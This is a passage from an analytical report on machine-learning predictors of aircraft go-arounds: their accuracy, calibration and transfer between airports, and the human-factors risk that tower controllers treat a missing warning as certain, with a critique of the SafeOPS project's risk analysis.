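A predictor with much higher recall would make a missing warning more informative, and some recent models seem to offer that. In a master's thesis written with the Spanish air traffic research centre CRIDA, *Analysis of the Main Causes of Aborted Landings and Real-Time Prediction*, Zuazo Angulo (2025) used a transformer neural network that updates its estimate every 5 seconds. Ninety seconds before the go-around or landing, the Barcelona model had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.79.

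However, Zuazo Angulo tested it on a set in which half of the approaches were go-arounds, while the thesis puts the share in real traffic at about 0.2%. The model gave a false warning for 23% of landings, so in 10,000 ordinary approaches it would produce about 18 correct warnings and 2,300 false ones. A missing warning would lower the chance of a go-around considerably, from 20 to about 3 in 10,000. But the controller would see a warning on almost one in four arrivals, and more than 99% of those warnings would be false. The thesis also left out go-arounds that the data could not explain, mainly those caused by an obstacle on the runway, so performance would probably be worse if all go-arounds were included.

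Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) report the strongest results on data resembling real traffic in *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction*. They used 585,680 arrivals at New York's Kennedy airport, of which 0.39% ended in a go-around. Their model is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier points in a sequence. It makes an estimate every half nautical mile, starting 10 nautical miles out. Its recall is between 0.86 and 0.93 and its precision between 0.34 and 0.60. They considered a missed go-around much worse than a false alarm, so they chose thresholds that favour recall, the opposite of SafeOPS's choice.

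By these figures, if the predictor gives no warning at 10 nautical miles, the chance of a go-around falls from 39 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. Kennedy had roughly 530 arrivals a day in that data, so the predictor would still miss a go-around about every six days.

The Kennedy results warrant caution. Ding and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test flights they used to measure performance, which makes the results look better than they would on new flights. Recall is also about as high at 10 nautical miles as it is close to the runway, whereas the SafeOPS and Barcelona models improve as the aircraft approaches. More than half of the go-arounds in the Kennedy test set had begun by the 2-nautical-mile point, compared with about 2% in the SafeOPS data. The airports may differ, or the researchers may have defined the start of a go-around differently, and either would make direct comparisons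 of recall unreliable.

Attempts to warn controllers of go-arounds date back at least to 2011, when *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds*, a NASA data record, mentioned a preliminary alert system. *Predicting airplane go arounds* (Figuet, 2020) reported a model for Zurich that caught half of all go-arounds with a false positive rate below 7%. At 7%, 10,000 landings would produce 700 false warnings and about 14 correct ones. Hernández and colleagues accordingly put the model's precision at 2%.

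*Sequential Prediction of Go-Around Occurrence* (Dai, Liu and Hansen) compared several methods on more than 100,000 approaches to Kennedy. A hidden Markov model, which treats the approach as a chain of unobserved states, generally performed best. For a model of this type at Kennedy, Hernández and colleagues cite a best recall of 42% and a precision of about 16%. They also cite a gradient boosting model for Philadelphia with a recall of 56% and a precision of 90% at 2 nautical miles, but a precision of only 66% at 6 nautical miles. SafeOPS's main advance was keeping precision high further from the runway.

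### Use in control towers

Published work on go-around predictors consists of prototypes and research projects. No control tower is publicly known to use one for live traffic, though an unpublicised trial is possible.

The American company ATAC has perhaps come closest to a product. ATAC's *Go-Around Prediction Service* (2022), a sales brochure, describes a real-time service that was still in development. NASA had funded an initial six months, and a two-year project was under way. Two ATAC employees also helped write the Kennedy study, which presents a demonstration web page and calls it "currently under development". In December 2024, ATAC was one of three winners of an FAA data challenge, according to the company's announcement (ATAC, 2024), and its entry included a technical paper on go-around prediction. ATAC's *Innovative Research*, an undated web page, lists the service among the company's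 research projects.

Europe's SESAR Joint Undertaking says further research must show whether the SafeOPS prototype is accurate enough to improve safety. Zuazo Angulo built another prototype, a web page called LandIA that uses open ADS-B data to colour live arrivals at Barcelona by their estimated risk.

### Calibration, changed conditions and clusters of misses

The figures of 20 and 28 in 10,000 are averages over all approaches without a warning. A display could instead show the model's go-around probability for each aircraft, and a controller might then take "2%" at face value. That is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 2% of approaches with a predicted chance of 2% end in a go-around.

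A model with high recall can still give inaccurate probabilities. At 1 nautical mile, the Kennedy model's warning threshold was a probability of 0.47. If its probabilities were accurate, more than 47% of the aircraft above the threshold should have gone around, but only 34% did. SafeOPS's probabilities may also be too high. Its artificial go-arounds made go-arounds about 14 times as common in the training data as in reality, which tends to raise predicted probabilities unless the developers correct for it.

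Rodrigues and Creen (2026) made such a correction in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control*. They compared predicted and actual incident frequencies and adjusted the predictions to match, which reduced a standard measure of error by about 10%. They used synthetic data and did not predict go-arounds, so their result illustrates the method but is not evidence about any tower.

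Calibration and recall can both get worse when conditions change. Hernández and colleagues divided their flights at random into training and test sets, so they tested the model on flights from the same months, and often the same days, as the training flights. The most important feature in the Munich model at 4 nautical miles was the week of the year. With less than two years of data, the model may have learned which particular weeks had many go-arounds, which would be of little use in later years. Testing it on a later period would have shown whether it had this problem.

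Ding and colleagues cite FAA figures for 30 major American airports, where the go-around rate rose by about a quarter after the pandemic, from 0.3% to 0.4% of arrivals. If a predictor's recall stayed the same, the number of go-arounds it missed would rise in proportion.

A model can lose even more accuracy when it is used at a different airport. When Zuazo Angulo applied the Barcelona model to Madrid, it classed almost every flight as a future go-around. The main cause seemed to be the model's use of distance to the far end of the runway, because runway lengths differ. A version without the runway-end features did better. A separate model trained on Madrid flights worked reasonably well.

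Controllers would notice a flood of false warnings at once. A model that stopped detecting go-arounds would be much harder to spot, because the screen nearly always shows no warning anyway. In the SafeOPS data, Munich had a little over 300 arrivals a day, which at the predictor's usual warning rate means one warning about every four days. If the predictor failed completely, nearly two weeks could pass before the lack of warnings became statistically suspicious.

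The model can miss go-arounds even when it works as intended. Zuazo Angulo found that the go-arounds the Barcelona model missed tended to begin closer to the runway than those it caught, and these late go-arounds leave the controller the least time to respond.

Go-arounds also bunch together in time and place. The number of go-arounds in the past hour was a useful feature in both SafeOPS models, which suggests that one go-around makes another more likely. At Kennedy, the go-around rate ranged from 0.19% on one runway to 1.11% on another. If a predictor with Munich's recall were used on the runway with the highest rate, an arrival without a warning would still have an 88 in 10,000 chance of going around, more than twice the ordinary base rate at Munich.

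Several missing warnings in a row are also weak evidence that an aircraft will land. If the later Munich version gave no warning at 6, 4 or 2 nautical miles, and the three estimates were independent, the chance of a go-around would fall from 28.5 to about 14 in 10,000. But the estimates use overlapping data about the same flight, and a go-around with no sign in the data at 6 nautical miles may have none at 2 either. The true figure is probably closer to 19 in 10,000, the chance based on the last estimate alone.

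## Why a forecast comes to be treated as certain

Nearly every arrival in the SafeOPS figures lands, so a missing warning should barely change what a controller expects. Humm and Abate still list over-reliance among the risks of AI tools in air traffic control. A user may trust the tool completely, shift the risk of the decision onto it and act on its output "as if it were deterministic and not probabilistic". They discuss this in one paragraph and give no example from their workshops. Other parts of their report describe conditions that could cause over-reliance, and experiments with conflict alerts give some indication of whether it would happen.

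### What controllers are used to seeing

A radar screen mostly displays observations, such as an aircraft's call sign, position and speed. Unless an instrument fails, these describe the aircraft as it is. Controllers also work with conflict alerts, which are simple predictions. The software extends the current tracks of two aircraft and gives an alert if they would come too close. The short-term version looks up to two minutes ahead. Humm and Abate sum up the information from these two sources as "something happened" or "something will happen if I don't react before".

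A go-around forecast is uncertain because two approaches with the same speed, height and weather can end differently. The controller therefore has to decide whether the forecast is certain enough to act on. Humm and Abate write that controllers, who are familiar with deterministic information, would have to learn to make this judgment.

Some existing tools also encourage controllers to draw conclusions from an empty display. The tactical controller tool searches a controller's sector for conflicts five to eight minutes ahead. Humm and Abate write that when it shows no warnings, the controller "can be assured that no potential conflicts exist at that time". Yet when they list the tool's benefits, they claim only that it may discover most short-term conflicts. Their assurance treats "most" as "all", and a controller might make the same mistake with a go-around predictor.

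Experience with conflict alerts could reinforce the habit of treating a forecast as certain. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical report for the FAA, discusses Conflict Probe, an American tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Controllers generally believed that it gave far too many false alerts. In engineering tests with recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, however, it completely missed so few conflicts that the engineers counted late alerts as misses instead.

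Controllers who use a tool like Conflict Probe learn to doubt its alerts and to feel safe when there are none. The opposite attitude suits the SafeOPS predictor, because about nine in ten of its warnings are right but it misses most go-arounds. Conflict Probe is for controllers who handle aircraft en route between airports, and it is unclear how far tower controllers share their habit.

### From a percentage to a yes or no

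The SafeOPS model calculates the probability that an arrival will go around, but the controller sees only whether the aircraft's symbol has changed colour. If the symbol changed colour at 50%, an aircraft with a 45% chance of going around would look the same as one with a 0.1% chance.

Humm and Abate had practical reasons for recommending a display that tells the controller only that a go-around "will or will not occur", which they considered enough if the prediction is reliable. They interviewed nine controllers in workshops that lasted four hours per participant. The controllers wanted a clear alert rather than a changing percentage to follow, because they look at an arrival's data for only a few seconds at a time.

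The predictor can't rule out a go-around. Even so, Humm and Abate describe its output as binary, either landing or going around, and they call an approach without a warning a predicted landing. A controller trained with these terms would have to remember that the two predictions differ greatly in quality.

Showing the percentage would create other problems. Humm and Abate ask what 80% would mean to a controller compared with 85% or 99%, and they describe two opposite ways people misread probabilities. Some people read every probability as closer to 50% than it is. They would overestimate a 2% chance of a go-around and would probably stay prepared for one. Others read probabilities as more extreme than they are, so they treat 90% as certain and 2% as impossible. A user may also ignore the number. Humm and Abate do not say which of these responses would be most common in a tower.

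Humm and Abate's workshops offer a hint that controllers might ignore a forecast's stated probability. Controllers were asked to imagine one forecast close to 100% and another of 50% or less. In both cases they expected to hold back the next departure, unless the weather was good and both aircraft were in the same wake category. This errs on the side of safety, but the decision changed little despite the large difference in probability. However, some controllers said their response would depend on whether the display gave an accurate 80% or an inaccurate 100%. They clearly understood that a stated probability can be wrong, at least in a workshop with time to think.

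Controllers could also misread the tool's overall accuracy figure, because it is easy to confuse "90% of warnings are followed by a go-around" with "90% of go-arounds are preceded by a warning". If the second statement were true at Munich, an arrival without a warning would have about a 3.5 in 10,000 chance of going around. The actual chance is about eight times as high.

Such a mistake is hard to correct in the half-minute or so between the estimate at 4 nautical miles and the take-off clearance.

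The controller also expects a landing from the start. Humm and Abate mention confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports an assumption and dismiss information that does not, as one reason for having conflict alerts. An alert can interrupt a controller's mistaken belief that two aircraft are safely apart. But the absence of a go-around warning fits the controller's expectation, and the landing a minute or two later seems to confirm both the expectation and the prediction.

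### Automation bias, complacency, compliance and reliance

Researchers use four terms for what people do with automated advice. In a tower they would look like this:

- Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue in place of one's own checking. An arrival looks fast and high on the radar, which would normally make the controller wary. The symbol has not changed colour, so the controller clears the departure anyway.
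- Complacency is reduced monitoring by someone who trusts the automation to give a warning. After the arrival passes 4 nautical miles, the controller stops glancing at it and updates flight strips, and so notices late that it is climbing.
- Compliance means acting on a warning. The symbol changes colour and the controller keeps the departure off the runway.
- Reliance means taking no precautions while there is no warning. The controller clears the departure without choosing a heading for the arrival in case it goes around.

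Compliance and reliance can both be reasonable, and the right amount of each depends on the tool. If nine in ten warnings are correct, it is reasonable to hold a departure after a warning. But it is unreasonable to drop the plan B just because no warning appears when the tool misses four in five go-arounds, as at Munich.

The terms overlap, but a controller can rely too much on the predictor without being complacent in the strict sense. The controller may watch the radar closely and see the go-around at once, yet have no plan for it. A controller shows automation bias by acting on a false warning despite contrary evidence on the radar, or by doing nothing about a suspicious approach because there was no warning.

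NLR's *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, a web page from the Dutch aerospace research centre, lists both kinds of failure among the hazards of another tool, a monitor that alerts controllers when an aircraft deviates from what it should be doing. The controller may ignore a correct alert, or may rely too much on the monitor and miss a deviation that produced no alert.

### What controllers learn from false warnings and misses

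False warnings mainly reduce compliance. Each one makes the controller do unnecessary work, and after enough of them the controller may respond late or not at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect.

Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because someone who has seen the tool fail to warn of an event starts to check the raw data again. In many jobs this is a drawback, since it takes attention away from other tasks. In a tower with a go-around predictor it would be a benefit, because a controller who expects the tool to miss some go-arounds keeps a backup plan.

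Humm and Abate expected this kind of correction. They thought a go-around after a predicted landing would make the tool look unreliable, and controllers would then trust and use it less. But the correction depends on controllers drawing the right lesson from a go-around the tool missed, and in most cases they would never need the missing plan.

By SafeOPS's rough figures, a Munich controller who handled 60 arrivals a shift would face a missed go-around in difficult conditions only once every 200 to 1,000 shifts. But skipping the preparation saves a little effort on every arrival.

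Wickens and Colcombe (2007) point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that how much people depend on a tool is also affected by how obvious its errors are. A go-around that the tool failed to predict is easy to see because the aircraft climbs away, but the controller's lack of preparation is much less obvious if no other aircraft was close by. Experience does not necessarily bring trust down to the right level. Wickens and Colcombe add that people may keep depending on automation when its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it.

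False warnings can be hard to recognise too. When controllers in the SafeOPS simulation received a false warning at 4 nautical miles, they ordered the arrival to go around. In real traffic, a controller who did this would never find out whether the aircraft would have landed, and the warning would look correct. Controllers could therefore come to think the predictor is more precise than it is, and might also trust it somewhat more when it gives no warning.

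### Experiments with controllers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers. Because controllers are trained to distrust assumptions, they might be expected to be less likely to treat a forecast as certain than the students who take part in many experiments. The study used two simulations of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share responsibility for decisions, and gave the controllers an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft.

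In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, it made errors, and the controllers were worse at detecting one conflict than when they worked without the aid. This is the most direct evidence that experienced controllers can still rely too much on an aid. But it covers only one type of event, so it is little help in estimating how often an aid's errors would mislead controllers in ordinary work.

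Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared an aid that tended to miss conflicts with one that tended to give false alerts. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. With an imperfect aid, their performance on the main task fell significantly. It fell somewhat further with the aid that missed conflicts, but this difference was only marginally significant.

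The controllers in that study also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. They seem to have noticed its errors, but their performance still fell below the level they reached with a reliable aid. Metzger and Parasuraman found a more serious fall for their particular conflict, with controllers doing worse than they did with no aid at all.

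Rein and colleagues collected 12 studies of imperfect automation and compared the performance of people with an aid to that of people without one. They used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, and a negative value means that people did worse with the aid.

Three of the studies compared aids that missed events with aids that gave false alerts. Rovira and Parasuraman (2010) tested certified controllers. Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested pilots and students who operated a simulated drone, and Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested students on a flying task. The results for controllers are for their main task, while those from the other two studies are for a secondary task. These two studies also compared each aid with no aid on two measures.

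| Participants | Share of events the aid caught | Share of alerts that were right | Effect of the aid (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers | 67% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Certified controllers | 100% | 75% | 0.49 (significant) |
| Pilots and students, drone | 67% | 94% | −0.43; −0.68 (significant) |
| Pilots and students, drone | 94% | 67% | −0.42; −0.78 (significant) |
| Students, flying task | 20% | 100% | −1.01; 0.37 |
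| Students, flying task | 100% | 56% | −2.23; −2.37 (both significant) |

The controllers benefited from the aid that caught every conflict, even though a quarter of its alerts were false. The aid that missed a third of the conflicts gave them practically no benefit, but on average it did no harm. This agrees with the marginal trend in the 2007 paper. The two publications have the same authors and similar comparisons, so they may cover the same controllers and should not count as independent confirmation.

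An average can hide what happens when the aid fails. Suppose controllers detect 80% of conflicts without an aid. With an aid that alerts them to two thirds of conflicts, they detect all of those. If their overall detection rate is still 80%, they must be detecting only 40% of the conflicts that the aid misses. This hypothetical example shows how an aid can have no overall effect in one experiment and still make controllers worse at detecting a particular conflict in another.

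Among the students, false alerts did much more damage than misses. The aid in the table that most closely matches the Munich predictor caught 20% of events and gave no false alerts. The Munich predictor caught 21% of go-arounds with a precision of 91%. The aid's two effects were in opposite directions and neither was significant, so this is one of the least informative results. Rein and colleagues had to estimate one of the two effects from incomplete data.

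Experts may also be reluctant to trust AI at first. Humm and Abate describe HARVIS, a European project that ended in 2021 and tested AI assistants with pilots in simulations. One assistant suggested when to go around. The pilots were interested but had little trust in the AI. Controllers might start out equally sceptical of a go-around predictor, which would protect them from over-confidence for a while. A short simulation can't show whether they would still be sceptical after a year in which nearly every arrival without a warning had landed.

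### Alerts in real control centres

The best evidence from real operations concerns false alerts. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 conflict alerts in American en route centres to find out whether false alerts had taught controllers to ignore true ones. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

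Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not respond to. But there was no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by members of the same team, reports nearly the same figures for 497 alerts at five facilities and finds no link between false alerts and losses of separation.

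If controllers respond properly to a system in which almost half the alerts are false, they should also comply with go-around warnings when one in ten is false. The comparison isn't exact, because go-around warnings would be so rare that a few false ones in a row could make a strong impression.

The results also suggest that these controllers were not complacent, since they acted before an alert rather than waiting for it. However, they could see the two aircraft converging. A tower controller usually cannot see a go-around developing in the same way, because nearly all the go-arounds in the SafeOPS data began in the last 2 nautical miles of the approach.

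Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied less with it. If the same holds in a tower, controllers would rely more on a go-around predictor than on conflict alerts, because at 4 nautical miles there is often nothing to visualise. This inference applies a finding about conflicts to go-arounds, but it makes the field study less reassuring than it seems.

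In later field work, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, investigated how common false alerts were, and what caused them, among 315 short-term conflict alerts in West African airspace. Such a study can start from a log of alerts, but reliance is harder to study this way because a missed event leaves no entry in the log.

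### Laboratory failure rates and real ones

Another objection is that laboratory tools fail far more often than any tool a control tower would accept. Per case, this is true. The results for the students' flying task imply that half the cases were real events. With the aid that caught only 20% of them, the chance of an event when there was no alert was still 44%. At Munich, the chance of a go-around when there is no warning is 0.28%.

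The SafeOPS predictor looks more reliable than the laboratory aid only because go-arounds are rare. It is less reliable when a go-around happens, which is when a controller would need it. At 4 nautical miles, its first version missed 57% of go-arounds at Frankfurt and 79% at Munich, whereas the laboratory aid given to the certified controllers missed 33% of conflicts.

The meta-analysis by Rein and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They defined reliability as the share of all cases that the automation classified correctly, and estimated that an aid improves human performance if its reliability is above 65%. Conflict Probe's reliability was above 65% when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left without an alert, but below 65% when they counted none of those pairs.

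The gap is even wider for SafeOPS. The predictor's reliability at 4 nautical miles is 99.8% at Frankfurt and 99.7% at Munich if every landing without a warning counts as a correct answer, but 41% and 21% if these landings are not counted. Rein and colleagues argue that a correct response should count only as far as it adds "informational value for the controller". By that standard, the lower figures are more accurate.

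None of these figures can serve as a pass mark. The 65% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossover point to estimate.

High laboratory failure rates may also make people look less complacent than they would be at work. A participant who sees the aid miss an event every few minutes has more reason to keep checking than a controller who sees hundreds of correctly predicted landings in a row. Rein and colleagues included only studies in which participants knew, or had learned in practice, that the aid made errors, so their results provide little evidence about people who believe a tool is practically certain to be right.

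Researchers use high rates because experiments with realistic ones would take too long. With arrivals 5 nautical miles apart, a controller in a simulation with Munich's rates would work for about 13 hours, on average, before encountering one missed go-around. An experiment could instead give each controller a long run of ordinary landings and then one missed go-around, but it would need many controllers because each would provide only one result.

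### From spotting conflicts to preparing for a go-around

No direct experiment on complacency with go-around predictions is known, and SafeOPS did not simulate a go-around that the predictor missed.

In the conflict experiments, the information needed to find a missed conflict was on the screen, so an attentive controller could have found it. In the tower, even an attentive controller cannot detect a go-around when the aircraft is 4 nautical miles out and the cause does not yet exist. What matters there is the controller's preparation, which a researcher would have to measure directly, for instance by timing the first useful instruction after the aircraft begins to climb.

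Whether a predictor would do more good than harm depends on how much preparation it displaces. Let r be the recall, G the average safety gain from a go-around with a warning, and C the average loss from a missed go-around for which the controller is less prepared than today. If false warnings are left aside, the predictor improves safety overall only if

rG > (1 − r)C

At Frankfurt, with the first version's recall at 4 nautical miles, G must be more than 1.3 times C. At Munich it must be more than 3.7 times C, because missed go-arounds are much more common there than go-arounds with a warning. If controllers prepare exactly as they do now, C is zero and any gain is enough. The experiments with controllers suggest that C may be above zero, but do not show how large it is.

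Newer forecasting research has focused on the model's output. Rodrigues and Creen, in their 2026 paper on risk forecasts for air traffic control, cite human-factors specialists who warn that opaque aids can lead to complacency or disuse. In response, Rodrigues and Creen provide calibrated probabilities and explain which factors raised or lowered each forecast. They did not test either with controllers, so their work does not show whether a controller who sees an accurate 2% forecast would keep a backup plan or treat the 2% as zero.

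## How the tool could add risk, and how controllers judged it

SafeOPS had no working tool to give controllers, so it could not observe them becoming over-confident. Instead, it drew up a risk model and asked controllers to judge it. Early on, Humm and Abate (2021) wrote in *D3.1 Risk framework* that the project needed to learn how controllers would use and rely on the tool, and what would follow if an aircraft did something unexpected, as in the case of a false warning.

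### A fault tree made of barriers

The 2021 review compared several established risk models, and the project chose the Accident-Incident Model from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic management in Europe. The model consists of fault trees, one for each type of accident. Abate and Humm used the trees for runway collisions, mid-air collisions, wake encounters, flight into terrain and runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway.

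Each tree has normal operation at the bottom and the accident at the top, with barriers in between. Most barriers are tasks that controllers or pilots carry out. If one barrier fails, the situation becomes more hazardous, but the next may still keep it from getting worse. Under each barrier, the tree lists the ways it could fail, then their causes, down to basic events such as a wrong position report.

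Two kinds of gate connect the causes. Under an AND gate, a failure happens only if all of its causes occur, so the probability of failure is the product of their probabilities. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probability of failure is 1 minus the probability that none of the causes occurs.

Invented numbers show how a new tool would enter such a tree. Suppose controllers misjudge the situation in 10 of every 100,000 clearances, and a predictor adds a separate cause of misjudgement in 2 of every 100,000. An OR gate joins the two:

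1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.00002) ≈ 0.00012

That is 12 in 100,000. A mistaken clearance does harm only if the pilot or driver also fails to notice the mistake, so an AND gate comes next. If pilots and drivers miss one mistake in ten, the result is 0.00012 × 0.1, or 1.2 in 100,000. Without the predictor it would be 1 in 100,000.

The arithmetic is valid only if the causes are independent. Abate and Humm also assume that EUROCONTROL's trees are accurate, complete and up to date. The tree for mid-air collisions on final approach came with estimated failure rates, but the tree for runway collisions was still under development and had none. SafeOPS could therefore add new causes to the runway tree but could not calculate how much they mattered.

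A fault tree is also poorly suited to a habit that develops slowly, because it gives each failure one probability. A controller might prepare for every go-around in the first month with a predictor and for fewer after a year. The 2021 review also looked at STAMP, which models accidents as the result of flaws in control loops and might have suited this problem better.

### Two new causes of a runway collision

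Runway management is the barrier that matters most here. It fails when a controller gives an inappropriate clearance and a pilot or driver carries it out. The controller may have had poor information, misjudged good information, or communicated badly.

Abate and Humm added one cause, "Misleading go-around prediction" (RBY.1.2.4), to the group for poor information. They also split the controller's misjudgement (RBY.1.3) into wrong assessments of the situation caused by the prediction and all other wrong assessments. Both have the same code in the text, RBY.1.3.1, presumably by mistake.

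RBY.1.2.4 describes the tool's output, and RBY.1.3.1 describes how the controller interprets it. The two are closely linked, since a false warning doesn't lead to a wrong clearance if the controller disbelieves it. Anyone putting numbers into the tree would need to know how often controllers misjudge the situation after seeing a misleading prediction, because treating the two probabilities as independent would give the wrong answer.

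The name "misleading go-around prediction" best fits a false warning, but Abate and Humm use the same part of the tree for a missing warning that makes the controller too sure of a landing. In the first version's results at 4 nautical miles, missed go-arounds are about 12 times as common as false warnings at Frankfurt and nearly 40 times as common at Munich.

Abate and Humm added new causes only to the runway collision tree. In the mid-air collision tree, they marked existing tasks that the tool would affect, such as forming an accurate picture of the traffic, detecting a conflict in time and giving the pilots correct instructions. They expected the tool to help with all of these. But if a controller has no backup plan when an arrival goes around behind a departure, the most likely harm is that the two aircraft come too close in the air. Abate and Humm mentioned this danger when they discussed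 separation, but added no cause for it to the mid-air tree.

### No warning and no plan B

When an arrival is approaching and the display shows no warning, the controller expects a landing, as controllers do today. According to Abate and Humm, the tool might make the controller more confident of this than the forecast justifies. The controller might then have no clear plan B, or not be ready to coordinate with colleagues, pilots and drivers. If the aircraft goes around, a conflict may follow. Abate and Humm call this a misuse of an "absence" of information.

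In this situation, the departing crew may hear a normal take-off clearance for an empty runway and have no reason to question it. In the invented example, pilots and drivers caught nine in ten mistaken clearances, but they could not catch any of these. If the predictor's 2 in 100,000 were all take-off clearances given without a plan, the result after the AND gate would be 3 in 100,000 instead of 1.2.

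Most of these lapses would still do no harm, because a lapse can only do harm if the arrival also goes around. At Munich that happens on 28 of every 10,000 approaches without a warning. Even then, the controller may improvise well or the traffic may be light.

### A false warning and a runway crossing

The tree fits a runway crossing prompted by a false warning better. The warning makes RBY.1.2.4 true, and the controller's conclusion that the runway will be free makes RBY.1.3.1 true. If the controller then clears a crossing, the barrier fails only if the driver or pilot enters the runway without noticing the danger.

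The tool would give a false warning in only 1 or 2 of every 10,000 approaches. For the hazard to arise, something must also need to cross at that moment, and the controller must break the rules against relying on assumptions and issuing clearances that could conflict. One of the controllers who reviewed the analysis wrote that the hazard "won't take place" for that reason. The judgement that this hazard is very unlikely is much better supported than the same judgement about plan B, because it rests on a known warning rate and explicit rules as well as the controllers' word.

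### A warning during a take-off

A correct warning could also add risk if it came late. If the departing aircraft is already rolling when the display shows that the arrival will probably go around, the controller may cancel the take-off clearance to avoid having two aircraft in the air close together. The departing aircraft should still be slow enough to stop, but it could run off the runway if the controller misjudged its speed, the message was unclear or the crew reacted late.

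The runway excursion tree in EUROCONTROL's model covered only landings, so SafeOPS drew a new one for aborted take-offs. The controllers called the scenario very abstract. An aborted take-off is hard to manage and can overheat the brakes, which might start a fire but more often causes a long delay. One controller recalled an aircraft that had aborted its take-off at about 90 knots a few weeks earlier and had to wait about 30 minutes before departing.

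Two of the workshop controllers accepted that the sequence was theoretically possible. The controller who described the hot brakes also listed stopping a departure before it reached a dangerous speed as a possible benefit of the tool. In their separate study of the display, Humm and Abate also treat cancelling the clearance as an option, depending on how fast the aircraft is rolling.

The timing of the warnings limits the danger. The risk analysis assumed that they would appear when the arriving aircraft was 4 to 6 nautical miles out. In SafeOPS's simulated example, that was before the take-off clearance, so only a later warning would have come after the departing aircraft had started to roll.

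### Hazards that a controller added

Two controllers who had not attended the workshops on the risk model filled in a questionnaire about it. One ticked "no" when asked whether the analysis covered every possibility for runway management, separation and runway excursions, and described hazards missing from the fault trees.

A controller who expects a go-around may turn a departure off its planned route, stop its climb or give instructions to a light aircraft flying by sight. Each extra instruction could be misunderstood, especially by private pilots who are unsure what to do. One controller wrote that they now give such instructions only when really necessary but might give them "a little more often" with the tool.

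The controller also wondered whether preparing a crew for a go-around might influence their decision to make one. Abate and Humm count such early instructions as a benefit of the tool, because the pilots would know in advance which way to turn. If the instruction made some crews more likely to go around, it would also help make the warning come true, and the tool's precision would look better than it was.

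Both hazards arise from warnings, so they would be rare. They also show that this controller expects to work differently with the tool than without it.

### What the controllers said

SafeOPS collected opinions about missing warnings from three groups.

| Controllers | How SafeOPS asked them | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nine, in interviews about the display | Open conversation after watching animations of traffic | All nine said a go-around without a warning would be like today's, when every go-around is a "surprise" |
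| Five, in interviews about the risk | Discussion | All five said they would always prepare mentally for an unpredicted go-around, whatever the tool showed |
| Two, by questionnaire | Rating from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("A significant amount") | For runway management, one rated how much the indicator would mislead them at 1, the other at 2 |

The same two controllers gave ratings of 2 and 3 for how much the tool would distract them from more important runway tasks. The one who gave the 3 explained that "active preplanning" would take more capacity than a "loose plan B".

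Abate and Humm concluded from these answers that the risks of over-confidence were theoretically possible but very rare. They call the negative effects "highly unlikely" and the chance of unsafe clearances "almost non-existent". *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions in a Go-Around scenario*, a project poster by Moens, Humm and colleagues, repeats that excess confidence in a landing or a go-around is "highly unlikely", but does not give the number of controllers behind that estimate.

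### How strong the evidence is

Agreement among five controllers is weak evidence about controllers in general. Even if the five were a random sample, their agreement would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 45% of all controllers answering differently. If nine controllers all agreed, the figure would be 28%. These controllers were not a random sample, and SafeOPS interviewed at least two of the nine together, so they may have influenced each other.

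Abate and Humm give the number of controllers who attended the workshops on the risk model as four in their main text and five in their appendix. The appendix lists the workshop questions and answers, but none of the questions is specifically about preparing for an unpredicted go-around, so the wording of the question that produced the unanimous answer is unknown.

The ratings of 1 and 2 are weaker evidence than they look. According to Abate and Humm, the two controllers rated how likely a warning "or absence of it" was to mislead them. But the question on the questionnaire was "How much does the GA [go-around] prediction indictor mislead you?", which is about amount rather than likelihood and doesn't mention the absence of a warning. A controller could reasonably have answered with false warnings in mind.

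The two controllers also gave their ratings after reading the project's own account of the risks. One of them gave the same five ratings for each of runway management, separation, runway excursions and flight into terrain. This looks more like a general opinion of the tool than four separate assessments.

The summary of the questionnaires contains an error in the tool's favour. For separation, Abate and Humm write that both controllers expected a moderate increase in the time available for their tasks, but one of them marked "minor reduction". They do report this controller's view under runway management, where they say it conflicts with other controllers' views.

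The workshop controllers agreed that the fault trees covered all the possibilities, but three of the five found the trees too complicated. They could follow the logic with guidance, which is enough to check whether each step makes sense but may not be enough to notice a missing possibility.

None of the controllers had used the tool. The nine who discussed the display watched animations based on recorded flights, in which an aircraft's symbol changed colour when the tool predicted a go-around. They then worked through their tasks again, assuming the display showed a go-around forecast. They did not do this for the far more common case in which no warning appears.

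The "surprise" answer came in reply to a muddled question. The interviewers asked how the display should behave when a go-around was "incorrectly predicted", gave an unpredicted go-around as an example, and asked what the controllers would do. Humm and Abate say the question produced no clear indications, but also report that all nine controllers agreed a go-around the tool failed to predict would resemble current operations.

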